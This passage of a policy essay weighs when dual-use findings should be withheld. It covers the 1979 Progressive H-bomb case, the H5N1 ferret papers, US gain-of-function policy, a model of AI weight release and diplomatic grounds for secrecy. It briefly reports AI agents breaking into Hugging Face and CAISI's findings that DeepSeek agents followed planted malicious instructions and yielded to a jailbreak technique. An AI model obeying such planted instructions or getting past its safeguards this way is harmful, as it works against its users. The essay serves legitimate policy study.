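The argument from disparity of risk is weaker, because Warren compared how bad the two mistakes would be without estimating how likely they were. If one mistake could lead to annihilation, even a minute probability of it outweighs the harm of suppressing a magazine article or a physics textbook. Warren could distinguish the article from a textbook because he found that the article contained vital concepts that were not publicly available. The case therefore depended on what other countries could already find out, and the experts disagreed about that. Warren declined to appoint a panel of experts to help him because he thought it would "merely proliferate the opinions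 of experts".

The standard of evidence did not constrain him much either. He found that the article *could* let a medium-sized nation move faster and *could* materially shorten the time that certain countries needed. A few paragraphs later he wrote that publication *will* result in "direct, immediate and irreparable damage". He gave no reason in between for treating the possibility as a certainty, and it is hard to see how harm can be immediate when it depends on another country building an industry over several years.

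After the injunction, two physicists continued the factual argument in letters that Morland (2002) made public in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate, had sworn a statement for the government. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, thought Bethe had signed it without seeing all the evidence. He sent Bethe published articles that he said had made the main principle common knowledge among scientists in several countries since 1976. Kidder also thought secrecy did some harm by giving people a false sense of security. In his view, the real obstacle to building nuclear weapons was the supply of fissile material, which governments ought to be controlling more tightly.

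Bethe was unmoved, replying that a foreign scientist would have to be very astute to put two of the articles together and get the idea. He was worried about countries such as South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists were competent but perhaps "not quite good enough to get the main idea on their own". Shevlane and Dafoe later called this position the Goldilocks zone. Bethe was not worried about West Germany or Japan, which could probably work out the idea but had decided against nuclear weapons.

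In his next letter, Kidder wrote that he and Bethe agreed on what each article contained but disagreed about how likely anyone was to collect the articles, and about what that person would then deduce. More reading could not settle this, because it depended on the abilities of people neither man had met. But Kidder had also wanted Bethe to read a secret 1977 letter in which Livermore's own classification officer reported that German scientists knew the principle. Bethe had still not seen it when he replied. Kidder believes that Bethe conceded the point in a cryptic handwritten note at the end of the correspondence.

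Publication elsewhere ended the case. Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had described his own design in a letter to a senator, and a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter in September 1979. The Justice Department gave up one day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The injunction had held back Morland's article for about six months. *The Progressive* published it that November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

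Hansen's letter supports Kidder's view, since it showed that a second amateur could work out much of the design from public sources. It does not show that Argentina's weapon scientists would have done the same. The lawsuit may also have made things worse. Hansen wrote in the middle of the controversy, and a group of government scientists complained that officials, by fighting so hard, had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which outsiders could not otherwise have known.

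Warren was guarding against something unlikely, so the fact that no nuclear war followed does not prove him wrong. A better criticism is that the delay had no obvious use. He was right that time can matter, but no one was working on a defence that six more months would have completed.

### Who has to wait

Warren also assumed that the countries he feared would be the ones that had to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, questions that assumption for AI. The paper, dated July 2026 and since revised, uses a mathematical model to examine whether society is better off if a laboratory withholds a dual-use AI model. It concerns the release of model weights rather than the publication of findings, so its results do not transfer directly, but some of its reasoning still applies.

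Commey divides the people affected into three groups. If the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute by stealing the weights, developing their own model or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and many have little money. Commey assumes that under restriction, the sophisticated adversaries and the defenders each search for a substitute with a chance of success that stays constant over time. In the baseline case, the adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find one and the defenders about 1.43.

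Restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. With the baseline figures, adversaries have about a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year, and defenders have about a 50% chance. If the AI model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to the defenders' expected capability at that date. Commey stresses that this is not enough to justify release. Opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have had nothing, gain almost the full benefit, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

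An incident in July 2026 shows how restriction can delay defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests for containing real attack commands, so the staff used an openly available model on their own machines. Commey notes that this is one company's account, with no controlled comparison.

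The full model compares four policies: keeping access controlled, giving selected defenders a head start before public release, releasing the weights immediately with safeguards, and releasing them immediately with minimal restrictions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted release in 6.8%.

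These percentages depend on input ranges that Commey chose for illustration rather than estimated from data, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The router figures had the same problem, but with one uncertain input instead of thirteen. The model is more useful for identifying what a reviewer needs to know than for choosing a policy.

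The effect of withholding the router's name depends on who could find it another way. State hackers can test routers themselves with the public AI model, so leaving out the name hardly delays them. A small waterworks with no security staff can't run those tests, so it would go on using a vulnerable router. But withholding the name also delays a petty criminal who would never have thought of routers, possibly for good. The reviewer has to decide which of these people matters most, and a general claim that withholding "buys time" doesn't settle that.

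Commey's formula for a head start carries over to findings more easily, because it concerns a race between a fix and an attacker. If defenders complete a fix at rate *μ* per year, attackers find the weakness at rate *λ*, and the delay lasts *τ* years, the chance that the fix comes first and within the delay is:

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

If the router's manufacturer takes two months on average to produce a patch and attackers take a year to find the flaws independently, a 90-day delay has about a 70% chance of working. In one of Commey's own examples, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year delay then works 11% of the time, and even an unlimited delay would fail about 89% of the time.

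Commey argues that before claiming that restriction gains time, a reviewer should name the groups affected, list each one's other routes to the capability, and state what protection defenders can put in place and when. The reviewer should also say what would reopen the decision, such as the release of a comparable foreign model. This would be a good minimum standard of evidence for withholding findings too. Warren's opinion would have met part of it. He described the countries that worried him in general terms and identified the step the article would shorten, but he had no protection for defenders to put in place.

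### What a trial can measure

Reviewers can use evidence for some inputs instead of guessing. They often argue about uplift, which is how much a tool improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured something close to it in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

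The participants worked through five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily have arisen by chance.

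Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that a novice would have a 27% chance of success with AI and a 12% chance without it. A reviewer who relied on them would have expected AI to add 15 percentage points, but the observed difference was slightly negative. The forecasts were too high for both groups, mainly because the DNA and virus tasks proved much harder than expected.

The AI models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so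 AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times as high. That interval includes the relative improvement the forecasters expected (27 to 12, or 2.25), so the trial cannot rule it out, though it gives good reason to doubt the success rates they predicted.

Still, the range is narrower. The highest figure in the interval is about three and a half times the lowest, whereas the invented range for the router spanned a factor of 100. The trial also produced findings that a reviewer could not have worked out by reasoning alone. For example, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

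The estimate has limits as a guide to whether to publish. It describes the AI models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill with them are changing. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or carry out the whole process. Most importantly, the trial measured what AI models add to a novice's abilities, not the harm from publishing a report about those models, which depends on who reads the report and what they do next.

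An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. The main result was probably easy to approve, since a would-be attacker would learn from it that chatbots had made no clear difference to whether novices finished. A result of 27% against 12% would have been more tempting to attackers and a more urgent warning to everyone else. If boards approved reassuring trials and held back alarming ones, the published record would make AI look safer than it is, and the next reviewer would use numbers from that record in the calculation.

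## What biology's dual-use rules say, tested on the H5N1 papers

Biologists and their reviewers faced these choices well before AI researchers did, and one case is unusually well documented. In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to predict how flu will behave in humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. An American advisory board reviewed the teams' two papers twice within about six months and changed its mind.

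### The request for cuts

Fouchier announced his result at a meeting in Malta, according to slides posted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. He then submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both.

The board thought the work was important, because until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. But it also thought the papers would let other people make such a virus. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the general conclusions without the "methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments", in the words of an NIH statement that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012) reprinted. It also wanted the authors to explain the public health benefits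 and their safety precautions. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors as "non-binding recommendations". People involved called the recommendation a first, as CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported. (CIDRAP is an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota with its own news service.)

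The board proposed much the same cut as removing the transcripts from the router report and keeping the success rate. The router's manufacturer could get the transcripts privately, but flu laboratories worldwide watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and may need the same details that an attacker would want. Redaction would therefore hurt defenders much more here. It also couldn't hide the main result, which had been public since the Malta conference.

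### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) discussed the papers with invited experts and officials on 16 and 17 February 2012.

Infection Control Today lists the participants in the talks: the two lead researchers, the journals, the funders, countries that had supplied the viruses, bioethicists, and the directors of several flu laboratories that work with WHO. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reported that the participants agreed that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more for public health than quickly publishing parts of them. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, said there was a preference for full disclosure but that the public's concerns had to come first.

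According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, the group reached consensus on every major point except full publication. Paul Keim, who chaired the American advisory board, and Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious-disease institute, did not support full publication. Many of the others had an interest in it because they had done the research, funded it or hoped to publish it. They also knew the work better than anyone else, so their preference deserves some weight, but the group was not neutral.

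The meeting probably mattered more for what the authors brought to it. They presented unpublished data, clarified several points and afterwards revised both papers.

### The second vote

The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read the revised papers, discussed them with the authors, and heard from public health officials, journal editors and security experts. The agenda also included a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

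The board also said it favours unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and near-term risk" to the public, or unless the dangers are so great that no benefit could justify them. The first condition is hard to meet because a reviewer has to show that the misuse would be both direct and soon. The second is an exception for catastrophic dangers, and how much research is withheld depends largely on how readily reviewers use it.

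The board reversed its position largely because its understanding of the papers changed. In the autumn it believed the details would let someone make a dangerous virus that spread between mammals. In March the majority concluded that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term.

The majority also saw more benefit than before, because new information about how the virus was evolving in nature suggested that the details could help laboratories watch for dangerous strains and governments choose vaccines.

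Another argument against redaction was that there was no workable way to share the redacted details with the officials and researchers who needed them. The board wanted a secure system for this, but nobody had built one, and many of the obstacles were legal. Without it, redaction would have kept the details from flu laboratories as well as from attackers. The board did not state how much weight it gave this problem.

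The six dissenters read the same revised paper by Fouchier and thought it was still "immediately and directly enabling". In their view, the altered virus did spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the natural one. Unlike Bethe and Kidder, who agreed on what the hydrogen-bomb articles contained, the board's members disagreed about what the paper showed, even though its author was there to answer questions.

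The dissenters also doubted the benefits. They argued that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in real time, and that too much attention to the laboratory version might distract from changes that mattered more in nature. This objection is strong because information helps defenders only if they can act on it, as Shevlane and Dafoe's framework implies, and the majority claimed only that the data "may" help.

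Michael Osterholm, a flu expert who directs CIDRAP, complained in a letter that the March briefing was "one-sided" and designed to produce its eventual outcome. His main example, CTV News reported, was that the board heard why the data mattered for surveillance but had no briefing on how well surveillance worked. His complaint weakens the majority's case on benefits, because the missing briefing concerned the point the dissenters disputed. It does not show that the majority misjudged the danger.

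The twelve in the majority still advised leaving out any additional information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They would therefore have considered withholding a paper that contained such information.

On 20 April, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board and had told the journals so, *The Scientist* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The episode delayed the papers about as long as the injunction delayed *The Progressive*, but during this delay the authors corrected and clarified their work, which gave the reviewers better evidence for their second decision than they had for their first.

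### Virus sharing

One of the majority's reasons concerned diplomacy rather than misuse. Preparing for a flu pandemic depends on countries sharing virus samples and data, and NSABB worried that redaction would make the United States appear to be withholding useful health information. It said this could "undermine valuable international collaborations".

The worry had a precedent in Indonesia, which stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO in 2007, objecting that companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. In 2011 WHO's member states agreed on a framework under which countries share pandemic flu viruses and get help with vaccines and other benefits in return. A country that sent samples abroad and could then read only a censored account of the research on them might reasonably feel cheated. Some of the countries that had supplied the viruses were at the Geneva meeting.

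The board cited harm to relations between states as a reason to publish, though officials usually cite it as a reason to withhold research. A reviewer who counts diplomatic harm therefore has to consider the harm from withholding as well as from publishing. The board's evidence was thin, since it described how other countries might perceive redaction but did not name one that had threatened to stop sharing. The dissenters agreed that cooperation was essential but still voted against Fouchier's paper, presumably because they thought the danger mattered more.

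The research itself was also a possible source of friction, which publishing in full would not have removed. The National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013) lists a WHO warning of 30 December 2011 about the research and the new framework.

### The Dutch export licence

While the Americans were reconsidering their advice, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. The health minister, Edith Schippers, described the requirement in a letter to parliament on 7 March 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). The government would consider health and safety risks before deciding whether to grant the permit.

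European export rules exist mainly to control trade in goods and technology that could contribute to weapons. The American debate had surprised the Dutch government, and UNODA's slides describe the export licence as the only instrument officials thought they had. Scientists objected that requiring a licence amounted to censorship.

Fouchier at first refused to apply, then did so under protest. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he might otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that he still could not send the revised paper to *Science* when NIH endorsed publication on 20 April. The Dutch government granted the licence later that month.

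Erasmus Medical Center then sued to establish whether the government could demand a permit. On 20 September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges held that publishing without a permit would have broken European law on the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would therefore have needed permits too.

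In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling. (UNODA's slides date the decision to 22 June, and Arms Control Law dates it to 15 July.) The judges held that the lower court should never have taken the case, since Fouchier had already applied for a licence and received it, so they did not decide whether publishing research counts as exporting it. To get an answer, a Dutch author would probably have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

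### American rules since 1985

In 1985, long before the H5N1 papers, President Reagan set a general principle for such cases in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, the government should classify such research if national security requires control over it. Otherwise the research should stay unrestricted, except as provided by statute.

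The board's first recommendation does not fit this scheme well, because it would have left the papers unclassified but incomplete. The health department avoided an open conflict by making the advice non-binding. Classification would have been awkward in any case, since one of the laboratories was Dutch and Fouchier had already announced his result.

After the dispute began, the government tried to deal with such research at an earlier stage. A policy issued on 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began, required federal funders to review work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Aftergood (2012), in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*, reported that the possible responses included classifying the research or ending its funding. The board welcomed the policy because it thought it was too late to start managing the risk once a paper was ready for publication.

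A 2014 policy gave research institutions a role in oversight, and guidance in 2017 added review of proposed work on potential pandemic pathogens. In 2024 the government replaced these with a single policy, which was quickly rescinded, according to Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025).

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 was tougher. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The order defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Violators could lose their funding at once and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order also called for a strategy within 180 days to control such research conducted without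 federal funding, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, was approved on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. If a project might be prohibited, the researcher's own institution first assesses it through a committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest. A new independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson reads the prohibition as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, the government would now refuse to fund the experiments, so no one would have to decide what to do with the papers.

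The policy is much milder about publication. Journals "should consider" special review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. Authors must describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks them to.

Two other provisions could matter more. Before a risky project gets funding, the researcher and institution must write a plan to reduce its risks, which becomes a condition of the funding. The plan can include warning journals before submission and other controls on sharing information. Institutions must also avoid releasing "information compromising national security", a phrase the policy does not define. In its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies, states that the policy is not meant to impede publication, but a cautious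 university lawyer could still read the national security provision broadly. The policy does not mention NSDD-189, but it leaves existing rules and guidance in place unless it expressly changes them, so the 1985 principle presumably still stands.

Much of this was not yet working in late 2026. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still listed none from NIH late that month. Research that NIH had already flagged as potentially dangerous remained paused.

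The table shows who could force a change to a biology paper and who could only ask.

| Reviewer | Power over publication | What happened with H5N1 |
|---|---|---|
| NSABB | Advice only | Asked for cuts, then mostly withdrew the request |
| US health department and NIH | Non-binding advice on unclassified papers; conditions attached to funding | Passed on the board's advice both times |
| WHO | Advice only | Hosted the meeting that preferred full papers later to partial ones sooner |
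| Dutch government | Export licence backed by criminal penalties, though its legal basis is unsettled | Held up Fouchier's paper, then granted the licence |
| Journals | Refuse to print or demand changes | Waited for the reviews, then published |

The journals had claimed this role years earlier. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reports that in 2003 a group of 32 editors urged their colleagues to withhold data that could help develop biological weapons.

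### What carries over to AI findings

The H5N1 experiments differ most from tests of public AI models in what they create. Fouchier and Kawaoka made viruses that had not existed before, so stopping the experiments would have prevented both the viruses and the papers. An evaluator who tests a public AI model against a router does not create the model's abilities. If a funder banned the test, attackers could still use the model, and the waterworks would know less about the threat. Biology's preference for early review therefore applies only partly to AI. A reviewer and the evaluator could agree before the test on what to do with any working attack, which would be better than arguing over a finished report. There is a stronger case for stopping the research when the evaluator plans to train a version of the model to be better at attacking routers, because that would create something new and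 dangerous.

The 2026 policy would not reach most AI research anyway. It exempts "purely computational" work, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, unless a foreign institution, person or country of concern is involved. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. So a federally funded team could use an AI model to design a worrying organism, and this policy would place no special restriction on publishing the design, even though it might contain the details an attacker lacked. For AI, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

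Lists of dangerous agents would be a poor model for AI. A list of 15 pathogens can stay useful for some years, but a list of dangerous AI models could be out of date in months. Even for biology, the government has now replaced the list with descriptions of harmful outcomes, which would work better for AI. A rule for AI findings could cover, for example, working attacks on software that the manufacturer has not patched, whichever model produced them. It would also be useful to adopt the policy's standard of likelihood, under which relevant experts must expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. This would exclude some far-fetched predictions of misuse, although experts could still disagree about the rest, as the board's members did.

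Institutional committees would be practical at universities, which already have similar bodies for biology. A small nonprofit may not have five qualified people who are independent of the project. The difficulty is worse at an AI company, because a committee of employees would judge findings that could embarrass their employer or delay a product. The biology policy bars members with conflicts of interest in the research under review, so an AI company that followed this rule would probably have to bring in outsiders.

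Funding conditions carry over least to AI. In biology they are the government's main source of power. A university that takes federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, including work funded by others, against the policy's definitions and report the risky projects every year. A private laboratory with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. The policy concedes that stopping all such research would take new legislation. It leaves privately funded work to a government working group, more than a year after the executive order asked for a strategy.

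For AI, that exception would cover much of the field, since private companies build the leading models and test many of them themselves. A condition on federal grants would bind a university team studying a model but not the company that made it. Companies can impose similar conditions on outside testers through access agreements like METR's with OpenAI, but a company has its own reasons to keep a result quiet.

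An export licence avoids the funding problem because it applies to anyone who sends controlled information abroad, so officials would have power even over a paper that no government had funded. But the Dutch case shows how uncertain this power is even for a virus. Under the European rules, applied research can need a licence but fundamental research does not, and AI evaluations would be hard to classify. Testing a commercial router looks applied, while measuring how a model's general hacking ability grows with its size looks closer to fundamental research, and one paper might well report both.

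## Diplomatic harm as a ground for withholding

In the H5N1 case, diplomacy was a reason to publish. With AI, officials increasingly have reason to worry that publication will upset another country, because governments have begun testing foreign companies' models.

### What counts as diplomatic harm

Diplomatic harm is the damage a reviewer expects publication to do to relations or cooperation between states. Suppose that waterworks in an allied country also use the router from the earlier example, and that the ally's cyber agency regularly warns the evaluator's government about attacks. The evaluator publishes the router's name, and criminals break into the ally's waterworks before anyone there has heard of the problem. If the agency responds by sending fewer warnings, the evaluator's government has suffered a concrete loss, because it can identify who stopped doing what. If the ambassador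 complains but the warnings keep coming, the ally is only displeased.

The same report could cause other kinds of harm. A minister at home who had approved the routers might face awkward questions, which is political harm. The report might also embarrass the ally's water minister, but that becomes diplomatic harm only if it changes how the ally treats the other government. The router's manufacturer might refuse to work with the developer of the AI model. That would be friction between companies, even if they are based in different countries, unless their governments get involved.

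A foreign government's displeasure can be an early sign of a concrete loss, so reviewers shouldn't ignore it. But if displeasure alone justified withholding, reviewers could withhold almost any unflattering finding about a foreign product.

Political and diplomatic harm are easy to confuse because one finding can cause both. A report that a trading partner's AI model is easy to hijack could offend the partner and make a government that had just signed a trade deal look careless. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether officials would still object if the finding offended the partner but made their own government look good.

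### How the law tests the claim

Governments have claimed diplomatic harm for a long time, and lawmakers and judges have had to decide how readily to believe them.

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules for classifying information in the United States. Foreign relations is one of eight categories of information that officials may classify, but only if they reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security and are "able to identify or describe the damage". They must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. The order also forbids them to classify information to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". It does not mention embarrassment to another country, which an official could still describe as damage to foreign relations.

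The order gives stronger protection to information from another government, because it presumes that unauthorized disclosure of that information causes damage. If British testers gave CAISI their results in confidence, American officials would not have to predict how Britain would react to a leak. But the order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or commissioned, so it would not cover a nonprofit's own tests of a public model.

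Officials can also decline to publish a report without classifying it, but anyone may then request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption for secrets kept "in the interest of national defense or foreign policy" covers only properly classified material, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* sets out. Other exemptions might still apply, for instance to drafts. Obama's order does let an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, but each document must be considered individually, and the agency's head, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part in or direct the decision.

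This standard can be lenient in practice. In a 2013 decision reproduced on FindLaw, an appeals court let the US Trade Representative keep a paper from trade negotiations secret. The Trade Representative had classified the paper, citing harm to foreign relations and an agreement to release nothing if any participating government objected. The court accepted the Trade Representative's prediction that release would limit American negotiators later, and thought judges were poorly placed to second-guess such predictions.

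Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information if releasing it "would, or would be likely to, prejudice" relations with another state. Even then, a public body must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. In 2008 a tribunal considering documents about arms deals with Saudi Arabia held that disclosure causes prejudice if it makes relations more difficult or forces diplomats to do repair work that would otherwise have been unnecessary, even without a measurable loss. Some displeasure from another state can therefore count as harm, but the public-interest test limits when that harm justifies withholding.

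The EU's rules on access to documents, in Regulation 1049/2001, have no such test for international relations. An institution must refuse access if disclosure "would undermine" international relations, however much the public would gain. The courts compensate by demanding more when an institution claims harm. The risk must be "reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical". In one case, the Council of the EU refused to give Sophie in 't Veld, a member of the European Parliament, a legal opinion on a planned agreement with the United States about bank-payment data. The General Court let the Council withhold the passages that would have revealed what the agreement might contain or what instructions the negotiators had, but not the rest. The Court of Justice rejected the Council's appeal in 2014. A reviewer of AI research could likewise withhold only the passages of a report that would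 cause diplomatic harm.

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the US government argued, among other things, that publication would hamper diplomacy. The Supreme Court ruled against it by six to three. Justice Potter Stewart, one of the two justices whose standard of harm came up again in the *Progressive* case, thought the government was right about some of the documents, but could not say that disclosure would "surely" meet that standard. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, feared that publication would destroy alliances and leave diplomats unable to negotiate. The court therefore found a serious prediction of diplomatic harm insufficient to stop a newspaper from publishing. But Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the study, had kept back its four volumes on negotiations because he did not want to disrupt the negotiations, so the newspapers never had what was probably the most diplomatically sensitive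 part.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| US classification order | Federal officials and others who handle the government's secrets | When an official wants to make government information secret |
| UK Freedom of Information Act | Public bodies, including the AI Security Institute | When someone requests information |
| EU access rules | EU institutions, including the Commission and its AI Office | When someone requests a document |
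| Pentagon Papers ruling | US courts and the government | When the government asks a judge to stop a publication |

None of these rules binds a private laboratory's internal reviewer. An AI company can refuse to let its researchers publish because a foreign ministry might be annoyed, and nobody can make it describe the damage. It could still adopt the tests. A reviewer would need only a few minutes to write down what damage they expect and why it is more than hypothetical.

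### The argument and the replies to it

To withhold a finding on this ground, a reviewer needs to believe all of the following:

1. A particular government would object to publication.
2. It would respond by doing something specific, such as ending an exchange of threat information.
3. It would not have done that anyway.
4. No milder step, such as warning that government first, would prevent the loss.
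5. The loss would outweigh what publication achieves, including any diplomatic benefit.

The argument for taking diplomatic harm seriously is that cooperation between states may be worth more than any single finding. If publishing one more test score would close a channel that two rival states use to warn each other about AI agents that have escaped control, readers lose little by not seeing the score. Governments can quickly close a channel that may have taken years to build.

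Diplomatic harm also tends to come from a different part of a finding than predicted misuse does. A reviewer worried about misuse can usually cut the transcripts and keep the success rate. But a foreign government is more likely to resent the success rate, because newspapers will print it. Withholding on diplomatic grounds therefore tends to remove the part the public can use, which makes the last premise harder to establish.

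Most reviewers have no training in diplomacy. A journal editor or a company's security team may be able to judge whether a transcript would help a hacker, but has no special ability to predict what a foreign ministry will do. They can ask their own government's diplomats, who know more about the first two premises. But the diplomats' advice is biased, because their job is to maintain relations and they aren't responsible for running infrastructure such as waterworks. A sensible reviewer would accept their forecast of the reaction but have someone else weigh it against the benefits of publishing.

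Diplomats sometimes favor publication. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a writer who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The government then held the results for months, which the writer blames on indecisive leadership at the Commerce Department. The article argues that allies will see restrictions on Chinese models as arbitrary unless the United States publishes its evidence. The writer also wants Washington to "degrade" China's AI developers, and so is presumably not very worried about angering Beijing, but the argument about allies does not depend on that.

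A more worrying objection is that a foreign government could suppress a finding just by threatening to take offence, so the states quickest to take offence would get the most protection. If the reviewer gives in, the government has lost nothing by making the threat and can make it again.

Some threats are sincere, and a reviewer who ignores a sincere one loses the cooperation. But Shevlane and Dafoe's question about misuse, what rule one would want the whole field to follow, is also useful here. If reviewers gave in to threats as a rule, governments would make more of them. Keeping promises of confidentiality would not have this effect, because a government cannot create a promise by getting angry. The trade paper fits this second rule because the United States had agreed beforehand that any participating government could block its release. However, officials might make such promises too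 freely and give a partner a veto over results that other people urgently need.

Withholding a finding can also damage trust. Suppose CAISI discovered that a popular foreign model was easy to hijack and said nothing, to avoid offending the developer's government. Allies whose companies used the model would wonder what else CAISI was hiding. Telling the allied governments privately would solve part of the problem, and would be enough if only a few agencies had to act. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody could privately brief every business that uses it. Senator Ted Budd cited such users when he asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, writing that its work on DeepSeek helps researchers, developers and companies avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Budd, 2026).

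### Testing a rival's models

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek are a good test because their findings might be expected to cause diplomatic harm. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

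The announcement was more insulting than the results. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said "American AI dominates". A reviewer worried about relations with China could have cut those remarks without removing any numbers. Companies deciding whether to use DeepSeek didn't need the remarks, but they did need to know about the 12-fold difference in hijacking.

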